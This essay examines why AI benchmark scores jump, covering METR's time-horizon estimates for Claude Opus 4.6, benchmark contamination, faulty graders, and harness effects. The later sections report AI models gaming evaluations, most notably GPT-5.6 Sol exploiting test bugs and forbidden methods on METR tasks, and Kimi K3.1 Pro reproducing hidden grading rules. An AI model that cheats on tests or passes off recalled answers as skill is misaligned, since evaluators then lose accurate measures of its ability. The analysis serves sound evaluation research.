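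Sun and Wang's result is therefore compatible with abrupt learning in single runs. Zhao and colleagues found a smooth average over many seeds even where individual networks either had a skill or lacked it. A leaderboard also averages over developers and training data, which smooths the curve further.

### Single skills and averages over many skills

Averaging over skills has a similar effect to averaging over models. Suppose a test has 100 tasks divided equally among some number of skills, and a model solves all of a skill's tasks if it has the skill and none otherwise. Each new release has a 10% chance of gaining each missing skill, independently of the others. If the previous release had none of the skills, the new one gains 10 points on average. The chance that it exceeds this average by at least 24 points depends on how many skills the test covers.

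| Skills covered by the test | Chance of gaining 34 points or more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 50 | about 4 in a million |

Real thresholds therefore raise the base rate of jumps on tests of a single skill, especially a skill that is useless until several parts are in place. A base rate of 10% or more is reasonable for such a test. In a broad index, thresholds in separate skills mostly average out, so they hardly change the base rate.

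The exception is a set of skills that all depend on the same missing ability. A model that cannot give its answers in the right format fails every subject in MMLU, and its overall score rises when it learns the format. Du and colleagues found about the same threshold for professional exams and school mathematics, in two languages. More recently, one new kind of training, used for reasoning models, raised scores on many tests at once. Someone who attributes a jump in a broad average to a real threshold should therefore be able to name a plausible common cause.

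Today's largest models may also have no thresholds left to cross. The experiments used small models or tested skills that the best systems mastered years ago, and Du and colleagues warn that larger models may not reveal new tipping points.

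## Estimates that rest on a few hard tasks

When only a few tasks are hard enough to test a model, its capability estimate can jump without any abrupt change inside the model. METR's time horizon is the best-documented example. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take skilled people about 14.5 hours. That was at least twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Observers had to decide whether AI progress had sped up or the model had exceeded what the test could measure.

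### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so times of four and nine hours give a task length of six hours. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

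METR fits the same kind of S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores. The logarithm of the time horizon *h* takes the place of the model's capability, and the logarithm of the task length *t* takes the place of the difficulty:

chance of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

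METR estimates the uncertainty in its result with a bootstrap, which repeats the fit on many randomly resampled versions of the data. For each version, METR draws task families from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It draws with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. Each version gives a slightly different time horizon, and the middle 95% of these form the confidence interval. The interval therefore accounts for luck in which tasks METR included, but not for wrong task lengths or a badly chosen curve.

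Running the model more times on the same tasks would not make the estimate much more precise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. If repeated attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but they did so in 83%. A model usually either can do a task or can't, so precision depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

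### How much one long task matters

Suppose an invented suite has 60 tasks, most of them short, and a model attempts each one once.

| Task length | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 18 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 16 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 7 |
| 8 hours | 6 | 3 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 0 to 4 |

Only the result on the four longest tasks is left open. Fitting the curve to each possible result gives these time horizons:

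| 16-hour tasks solved | Share of all tasks solved | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 5.8 hours |
| 1 | 75% | 7.5 hours |
| 2 | 77% | 10.7 hours |
| 3 | 78% | 19.6 hours |
| 4 | 80% | 74 hours |

Each extra success adds less than two percentage points to the share of tasks solved. But the third success nearly doubles the time horizon, and the fourth nearly quadruples it. The last two estimates are also longer than any task in the suite, so they come from extending the curve beyond the data.

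This is why saturation raises the upper end of the interval. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the model solved three of the four 16-hour tasks, the single failure would be missing from about 36% of the bootstrap draws. Those draws contain little evidence against a very long time horizon, so some of them produce extremely high estimates. The lower end varies less because the model's many successes on shorter tasks rule out a short time horizon.

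METR's longest tasks in early 2026 took people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the model's estimate from 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR could not simply add longer tasks. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take that much time away from their jobs.

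Failures on easy tasks can also distort the estimate, by raising it. In the invented suite, if a model that solves one of the 16-hour tasks fails one more of the one-hour tasks, its time horizon rises from 7.5 to 7.8 hours, even though it did worse. The extra failure makes the best-fitting curve shallower, so the curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

METR found a much larger effect of this kind in the real data. When its analyst changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had only improved. Of the alternatives METR tried, a curve with the same slope for every model predicted unseen results best. It is also less sensitive to a stray failure on an easy task.

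### The readings of early 2026

METR revised its estimates twice within about two months, so some models have more than one:

| Estimate | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, first estimate | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger task suite | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | about 14.5 h | 6 to 98 h |
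| Claude Opus 4.6, after a repair to the model fit | 11 h 59 min | about 5 to 66 h |
| An early Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

Thomas Kwa, a main author of the method, wrote about the first of these estimates, for Opus 4.5, that METR means its error bars literally. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The corrected interval for Opus 4.6 is even wider, spanning more than three and a half doublings. At a doubling time of four months, that is over a year of progress.

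In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the grader was faulty, or models could pass without doing the task. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. As a result, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The new suite also changed the estimates themselves. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes most of these changes to the different tasks and to chance. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, but this made very little difference on the new suite for the three models it compared.

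The second revision corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. Until 3 March 2026, the procedure included a penalty on steep slopes. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow, which raised the estimated time horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest. Removing it cut recent estimates by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

The published number was wrong, but the error accounts for only a small part of the rise between the two Claude models. After the correction, Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 53 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was about 2.5 times as long. A further correction would have to lower Opus 4.6's estimate by 59% to eliminate the difference.

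METR's analysis in March 2026 tried several other changes, and none of them alone is large enough:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves, recent models | down by up to 35% |
| Private tasks only, Opus 4.6 | down 40%, to 7 h 11 min |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours, recent models | down 10% to 15% |
| Allowing for noise in task lengths, Opus 4.6 | down roughly 25% to 40%, very uncertain |

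Task lengths are noisy. According to METR, 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The tasks listed as longest probably also include more overestimates than underestimates, because overestimating a task's length can put it in that group. That would especially inflate the time horizons of the best models.

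Two of the corrections together almost remove the jump. On private tasks only, with an allowance for noise, METR's standard curve gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, hardly longer than Opus 4.5's uncorrected estimate. The same corrections might lower Opus 4.5's figure too, so this comparison is somewhat unfair. Comparing the two models directly is also fairer than comparing their intervals, because both attempted the same tasks and an unusually easy selection would have helped both.

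The private-task result depends on very few tasks, because nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public research-engineering tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Contamination is possible because the tasks are public, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorized answers. The tasks are also optimization problems, which Opus 4.6 seems especially good at in general. The most likely explanation is therefore that Opus 4.6 really did improve at one kind of work, and that this improvement had a large influence on the result because the suite is small.

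Even when measured correctly, a doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for the models and compared this with how long it took humans. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. A model's time horizon can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects models from the GPT-4 period, and for the strongest models the revised curves nearly coincide with the usual one. Nobody knows whether there is a similar flat stretch beyond 30 hours.

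### Whether the speed-up was an artifact

By spring 2026, many people took the Opus 4.6 estimate as a sign that progress had accelerated. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued from the new suite that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. In April, Lee replied that the interval was too wide to tell whether the recent acceleration was real "or just a statistical artifact".

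The doubt was reasonable, because a short trend depends heavily on its last point. The time horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, about an hour in March 2025, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The table shows the average doubling time between these points, first with the 12-hour estimate and then with 6 hours instead.

| Period | Doubling time if Opus 4.6 is at 12 hours | Doubling time if it is at 6 hours |
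|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2026 | 5.8 months | 6.3 months |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | 3.1 months | 4.3 months |

Halving the last estimate hardly changes the seven-year trend, which covers more than 14 doublings, but it changes the doubling time for the latest 11 months by almost 40%. METR fits its lines through many models instead of two, so a single estimate has less influence than in this calculation, but it still affects a short trend more than a long one.

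Whether Opus 4.6 was a jump also depends on which trend it is compared with. Starting from one hour in March 2025, METR's original doubling time of about seven months predicts three hours for February 2026, which is below the whole interval for Opus 4.6, both before and after the repair. METR's faster trend since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days, predicts about six hours, which was at the edge of the first interval and inside the repaired one. So the estimate was good evidence against the old pace, but only weak evidence that progress had sped up again in early 2026.

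New data settled most of the argument by showing that the acceleration relative to the original seven-month trend was real. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase every year, the pace the LessWrong post had estimated. METR had added new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on them.

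The individual estimate was less reliable than the trend. A line that starts at one hour in March 2025 and doubles every 3.6 months reaches about eight hours in February 2026. The first estimate for Opus 4.6 was nearly twice that, though eight hours was well within its interval. The comparison is approximate because a new set of tasks can shift every time horizon up or down.

One expert's forecasts show how much a single estimate can influence people. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40. In March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that these forecasts already felt much too conservative, but warned readers not to take the 12 hours literally. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast but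 comes from a different set of tasks.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis from 29 November, examined the human task times on which every estimate depends. Carrying the uncertainty in these times through to the final results widened the intervals for individual models by 14%. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than others by as much as people typically differ, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, since a person who gives up after five hours has shown that the task may take longer than that. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

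The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor cancels out. Suppose four successive models have measured time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, but the true values are 2.3 times as long. The true time horizons are then 2.3, 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4 hours, which also double with every model. The estimated pace is correct even though the estimate for each model is far too low.

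Errors that grow or shrink with task length do not cancel in this way. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which the published data cannot rule out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true pace would be faster than the measured one. Kwa reports a related concern from a colleague, who notes that most long tasks have only estimated lengths. If METR has consistently misjudged those lengths, it may also have misjudged the acceleration in 2025.

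The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate more than the choice of human completion times does. METR's larger suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, because it gave older models lower time horizons and newer models higher ones. Every version still shows rapid exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. A trend can therefore be right even if any one point on it is off by a factor of two or more. A claim about the trend, such as that time horizons now double several times a year, deserves more confidence than a claim that one release was twice as capable as the last.

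### Time horizons and real work

A different objection is that the points and the trend are accurate but don't describe ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons with new data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. Naam used the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, which is much shorter than the usual 50% time horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 80% figure was a little over an hour and the 50% figure was 12 hours. For the same models, Naam's benchmark-based figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

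Naam's comparison uses time horizons that others inferred from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not ones METR measured, so any error in predicting one benchmark from others would also affect the ratios. Critics told Naam that the index may be the wrong basis for the comparison and that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. An impossible task would lower a model's success rate at work without showing any weakness in the model.

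A large gap would still not be surprising. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while much real work depends on knowledge of a particular project and on other people. Kwa also points out that any automatically graded task could be used for training, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overestimate performance elsewhere. METR's earlier research found that time horizons vary greatly between fields. They were similar in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

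Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a more direct test, in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. This is a demanding standard at a single organization, and a model that falls short of it may still save users a lot of time.

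METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks too, although they lag on them.

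If time horizons on real work were always one fortieth as long as those on benchmarks, they would double just as often. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If that continues, the doubling time of 3.6 months will be correct for METR's tasks but too short for the work companies want done. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a second trend, just as one long time horizon in February was too little to establish the first.

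## Leaked answers, faulty graders and cheating models

Sometimes a model gets a high score without doing the work, or without doing it as asked. Its training data may have contained the answers, the grader may have accepted incorrect work, or the model may have broken the rules of the test.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Training data that contain test questions, answers or hidden grading rules | A high score on that test but not on new questions | The model recites test material, or does worse on reworded questions |
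| Lenient grading | Wrong or incomplete work | A pass | Work with a deliberate mistake in it also passes |
| Cheating | An attempt that exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method | A pass, unless someone notices | The transcript shows the forbidden steps |

A lenient grader makes a model's score wrong, and so does cheating if the test's rules forbid it. When test answers have leaked into the training data, the score is usually still accurate, but people mistake the model's recall of those answers for skill.

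### Answers in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, where many benchmark questions and solutions are available. An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) indicates how much training on this material can raise a score. A small model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another copy, trained on slightly fewer examples that included three repetitions of all six benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. A copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples reached 61.2%. The score alone does not show whether a ten-point gain came from leaked answers or from far more training.

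Contamination causes a jump only if a new model has seen more of the test than earlier ones had. If all of them have seen the same questions, the trend already includes the effect. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared models' accuracy on original questions with their accuracy on paraphrases. In models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, leakage added about 19 percentage points. But when Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models by accuracy on the paraphrases instead of the originals, no model moved more than three places.

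Those 47 models are mostly old, and the method can miss a model that trained on paraphrased test questions. One such model showed no advantage on the original questions and was detected only when tested on entirely new ones.

More recent evidence shows that one model can gain much more from leaked answers than its rivals. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have finished only the first stage of training and continue whatever text they receive. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out the next test questions in order, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, and copied a spelling mistake from the original. A DeepSeek base model reproduced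 9%.

The researchers then recalculated the scores, marking every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first to last among the four. That correction is too harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved many of the questions it had seen. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%, which is a poor measure of its programming ability. On the other hand, the method misses leaked questions that a model remembers but doesn't recite.

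Contamination can also make a training method look like a breakthrough. In several studies, Qwen2.5 models scored higher on mathematics tests even when researchers rewarded them at random or for wrong answers during training. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the gain had to come from something already in the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that it came partly from memory of the test questions. Other model families, such as Llama, seldom showed the same gains. The paper also introduces a program that generates new arithmetic problems, so that others can test such claims on uncontaminated questions.

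### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth to ninth

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis, a private firm that tests AI models, combines ten tests into an Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model scored 55 and came fourth. Within about a week, the firm replaced the index with a new version, in which private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the weight. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reported that Kimi had dropped to ninth. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 46 points, 12 behind the leader. On the old index, the best open model had been three points behind the leader.

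Pearl connected the new private questions with "benchmaxxing", which means training a model on old questions to prepare it for tests. If Kimi had been trained on the public questions, its score would have fallen when private ones replaced them. Its score did fall, but this is only weak evidence of such training, because the index also changed in other ways.

The new version added a coding test and Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research tasks. It also upgraded three tests and removed three others. Kimi was furthest behind the best model on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 34% against 63%, and on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of an older exam, where it scored 37% against 68%. At their weights in the index, these two tests account for about seven of the 12 points between Kimi and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis describes some of the other tests as private,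 but not these two. A model that was weak at science but had never seen a test question would have fallen in much the same way.

Training priorities may explain such a weakness. Pearl quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who had talked to many Chinese laboratories and found that they had not prioritized mathematics and science. This is one person's account, but it fits the pattern of scores. Moonshot's models also sometimes do well on private tests. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Moonshot's previous model had come second on a fully private test of office work.

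*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found more direct evidence of leakage in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test that stayed in the index and gives models tasks to complete through a computer's command line. Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned hidden grading rules it had never received while solving nine of the 63 tasks, compared with one for Kimi K3. One task asked for a piece of music in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check.

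A capable model could guess some of these rules, since harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges, and the count came from an automatic judge. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* set out to reproduce a report by Schaeffer and Räuker, who had a finding that is harder to explain away. When they edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept applying the old rule.

But this leakage cannot explain the fall, because Kimi still leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the new index, with 67%. If Kimi had failed all nine of those tasks, its score on that test would be about 14 points lower. The test makes up 10% of the index, so Kimi's index score would drop by only about 1.4 points.

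Kimi's drop on altered tasks isn't distinctive either. Its score on 89 software tasks fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or starting code changed slightly, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell almost as far, from 75.8% to 62.5%, so the altered tasks may simply be harder. Most likely, Kimi had seen some test material and was also weak at science, and the weakness did more to lower its rank.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

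SWE-bench Verified had both leaked solutions and faulty grading. Its tasks come from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark and keeping 500.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

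- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded particular details of the code and rejected other correct solutions. One test looked for a function by a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that didn't cheat could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to show real progress.

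OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included details from memory about the later software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions word for word.

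These findings give good reason to doubt the latest gains, but much less to doubt the earlier ones. Thirty-one tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. The doubling from 40% to over 80% required about 200 more solved tasks. Memorization may have helped with some of those, but OpenAI did not estimate how many, and it still regards the benchmark as a strong signal of progress in its early period.

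OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 of its tasks published the next day, reported that many tests barely checked the required feature. OpenAI retracted the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken.

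Human reviewers marked 34.1% of the tasks as broken, and for 9.4% the main fault was a test that let incomplete work pass. That leaves about 25% with faults that could make a correct solution fail. If those tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, no model could honestly score above about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so either it guessed or remembered some hidden requirements, or some of the "broken" tasks were solvable. A score above the honest maximum is a stronger sign of error than a score above the trend.

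### Graders that pass wrong work

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had faults in the tasks, such as shortcuts or impossible requirements, and seven had faults in the grading. All ten fell short in how they reported results.

The largest benchmark faults could account for almost any jump. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without solving a single task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. On the airline section of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that did nothing scored 38% and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. This happened because 38% of the requests are impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket, and the grader passes any agent that leaves the booking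 records unchanged on those requests.

A grading fault like this can exist for years without causing a jump, until a new model behaves in a way that triggers it. Suppose a test has 100 requests, 38 of them impossible, and two models each complete 31 of the other 62. The older model always tries to change something, so it fails all 38 impossible requests and scores 31%. The newer one gives up whenever it gets stuck, so it passes all 38 and scores 69%. A model that correctly recognized the impossible requests would also pass them, so the score doesn't show whether a model recognized them or just gave up.

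At least three of the ten benchmarks therefore had grading or security faults that could change a score by more than 24 points. The earlier invented example assumed gross errors in 5% of tests, which may be too low for agent benchmarks of that period. But a fault affects a published score only if a model's work triggers it, so three in ten is too high a base rate for wrong scores.

Newer benchmarks have similar faults. The researchers behind *Veritas* (2026) checked graders by running them on work whose quality they knew:

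| Benchmark | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 27 of 82 tasks passed wrong work or rejected correct work |
| DeepSWE | 36 of 106 gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece missing |
| MCP-Atlas | 72 of 500 gave different verdicts on identical work |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6 of 66 passed a deliberately damaged result |

These counts show that the graders can make mistakes, but not how often real models submit work that exposes them.

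The broadest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used an AI system to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety. The exact rate is uncertain because, on one benchmark, only 58% of the system's findings closely matched faults that the maintainers had independently decided to fix, although the maintainers had missed some faults too.

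### Why repairing a test can raise scores

Graders also reject correct work, which hides ability. Let *s* be the share of tasks that a model really completes, *r* the share of correct work that the grader rejects, and *f* the share of wrong work that it passes. The score is then:

score = (1 − *r*)*s* + *f*(1 − *s*)

If *r* and *f* are both 10%, a weak model that completes 20% of the tasks scores 26%, and a strong model that completes 90% scores 82%. Repairing the grader lowers the weak model's score by six points and raises the strong model's by eight, although neither model has changed.

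Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a repaired version, 2.1. Most of the 19 agents they tested scored higher on the repaired version, though the two weakest scored lower, and scores changed by up to 12 points. On five tasks, the average success rate rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mainly because the old graders had rejected valid solutions. Other repairs made tasks stricter. The agents' ranking stayed much the same, with no agent moving more than three places.

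Comparing an old model's score on version 2.0 with a new model's score on version 2.1 could therefore show a jump that came partly from the repair. The new score would be more accurate, but the size of the gain would be wrong. Rerunning the old model on the repaired test avoids this mistake.

Other audits have found similar amounts of hidden ability. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that graders had marked as failures, on five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop programs. The verdict was wrong in 15.3% of them, because the agent had succeeded (10.7%) or the task was broken (4.7%). The review covered only failures, so it does not show how many passes were wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, which lowered a leading agent's score on the 46 tasks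 by 28 points.

When Wang and colleagues removed faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. On these two benchmarks, the faults had lowered scores more than they had raised them. A high score on a test therefore isn't necessarily too high just because the test is faulty.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and three readings of one test

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

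| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

For example, suppose a model cheats on all four 16-hour tasks in the invented 60-task suite from the discussion of time horizons, and its other results stay the same. Its time horizon is 5.8 hours if those attempts count as failures, 8.4 hours if the evaluator discards them, and 74 hours, almost 13 times the lowest figure, if they count as successes.

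Counting the attempts as failures makes the estimate too low if the model could have completed those tasks honestly. Any cheating that METR missed would make the estimate too high, so even the 11.3-hour figure is not a firm lower limit.

Discarding the attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample. They probably aren't, because a model is more likely to cheat when a task is hard. Without those attempts, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The interval spans nearly ten doublings, compared with about three and a half for Claude Opus 4.6.

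Counting the attempts as successes treats getting credit for a task as equivalent to doing it. Finding a weakness in a test may take skill, but not the skill the test is supposed to measure. The result also far exceeds the task lengths METR can test. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

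METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It added that prompt wording and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might find a different rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under the usual rule the model was roughly level with Opus 4.6. That comparison is only as reliable as the 11.3-hour estimate, and the model's ability without cheating could be well above that estimate.

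METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. Using the trend alone to reject a jump would be circular, because any real jump departs from the trend. The other scores strengthen the conclusion, although they came from the developer. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

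The best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours in November. This supports METR's judgment, because a model released months earlier is very unlikely to have had a true time horizon ten times as long.

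## Same model, different harness

A better harness can raise a model's score as much as leaked answers or cheating can, but it does so through work the model actually did.

### Why small changes around a model add up

A harness's memory, tools, retries, checks and time limits hardly matter for a single exam question, but their effects compound in a task with many steps that must all succeed, just as token errors compound in an exact-match score.

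Suppose a task has 30 independent steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. The model completes the task 21% of the time. If a check catches half of the mistakes and lets the model redo those steps, success per step rises only from 95% to 97.4%, but the model completes the task 45% of the time.

Other changes can make a task possible or impossible. If the harness keeps only the last ten steps, then by step 25 the model can no longer use what it learned at step 3. If the budget runs out after 25 steps, every model fails a task that needs 30. A model that can run code can test an idea on a thousand cases instead of working through a few in writing.

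### Claude Opus 5 at 30% and at 100%

The clearest recent case involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games on a grid of colored cells. As the ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. People can solve every game, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

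The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number that first-time human players take. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. If six levels had weights of 1 to 6, for example, an agent that played as efficiently as a person but finished only the first two levels would score 14%. Towards AI reports that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so a harness that helps a model think and remember can raise its score by helping it finish more levels and use fewer actions.

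On 24 July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's new model, then the highest score. Four weeks later, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the same model had scored 100% as part of AVO, an agent system the company had first used to speed up code for graphics processors. AVO completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games. It has a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck.

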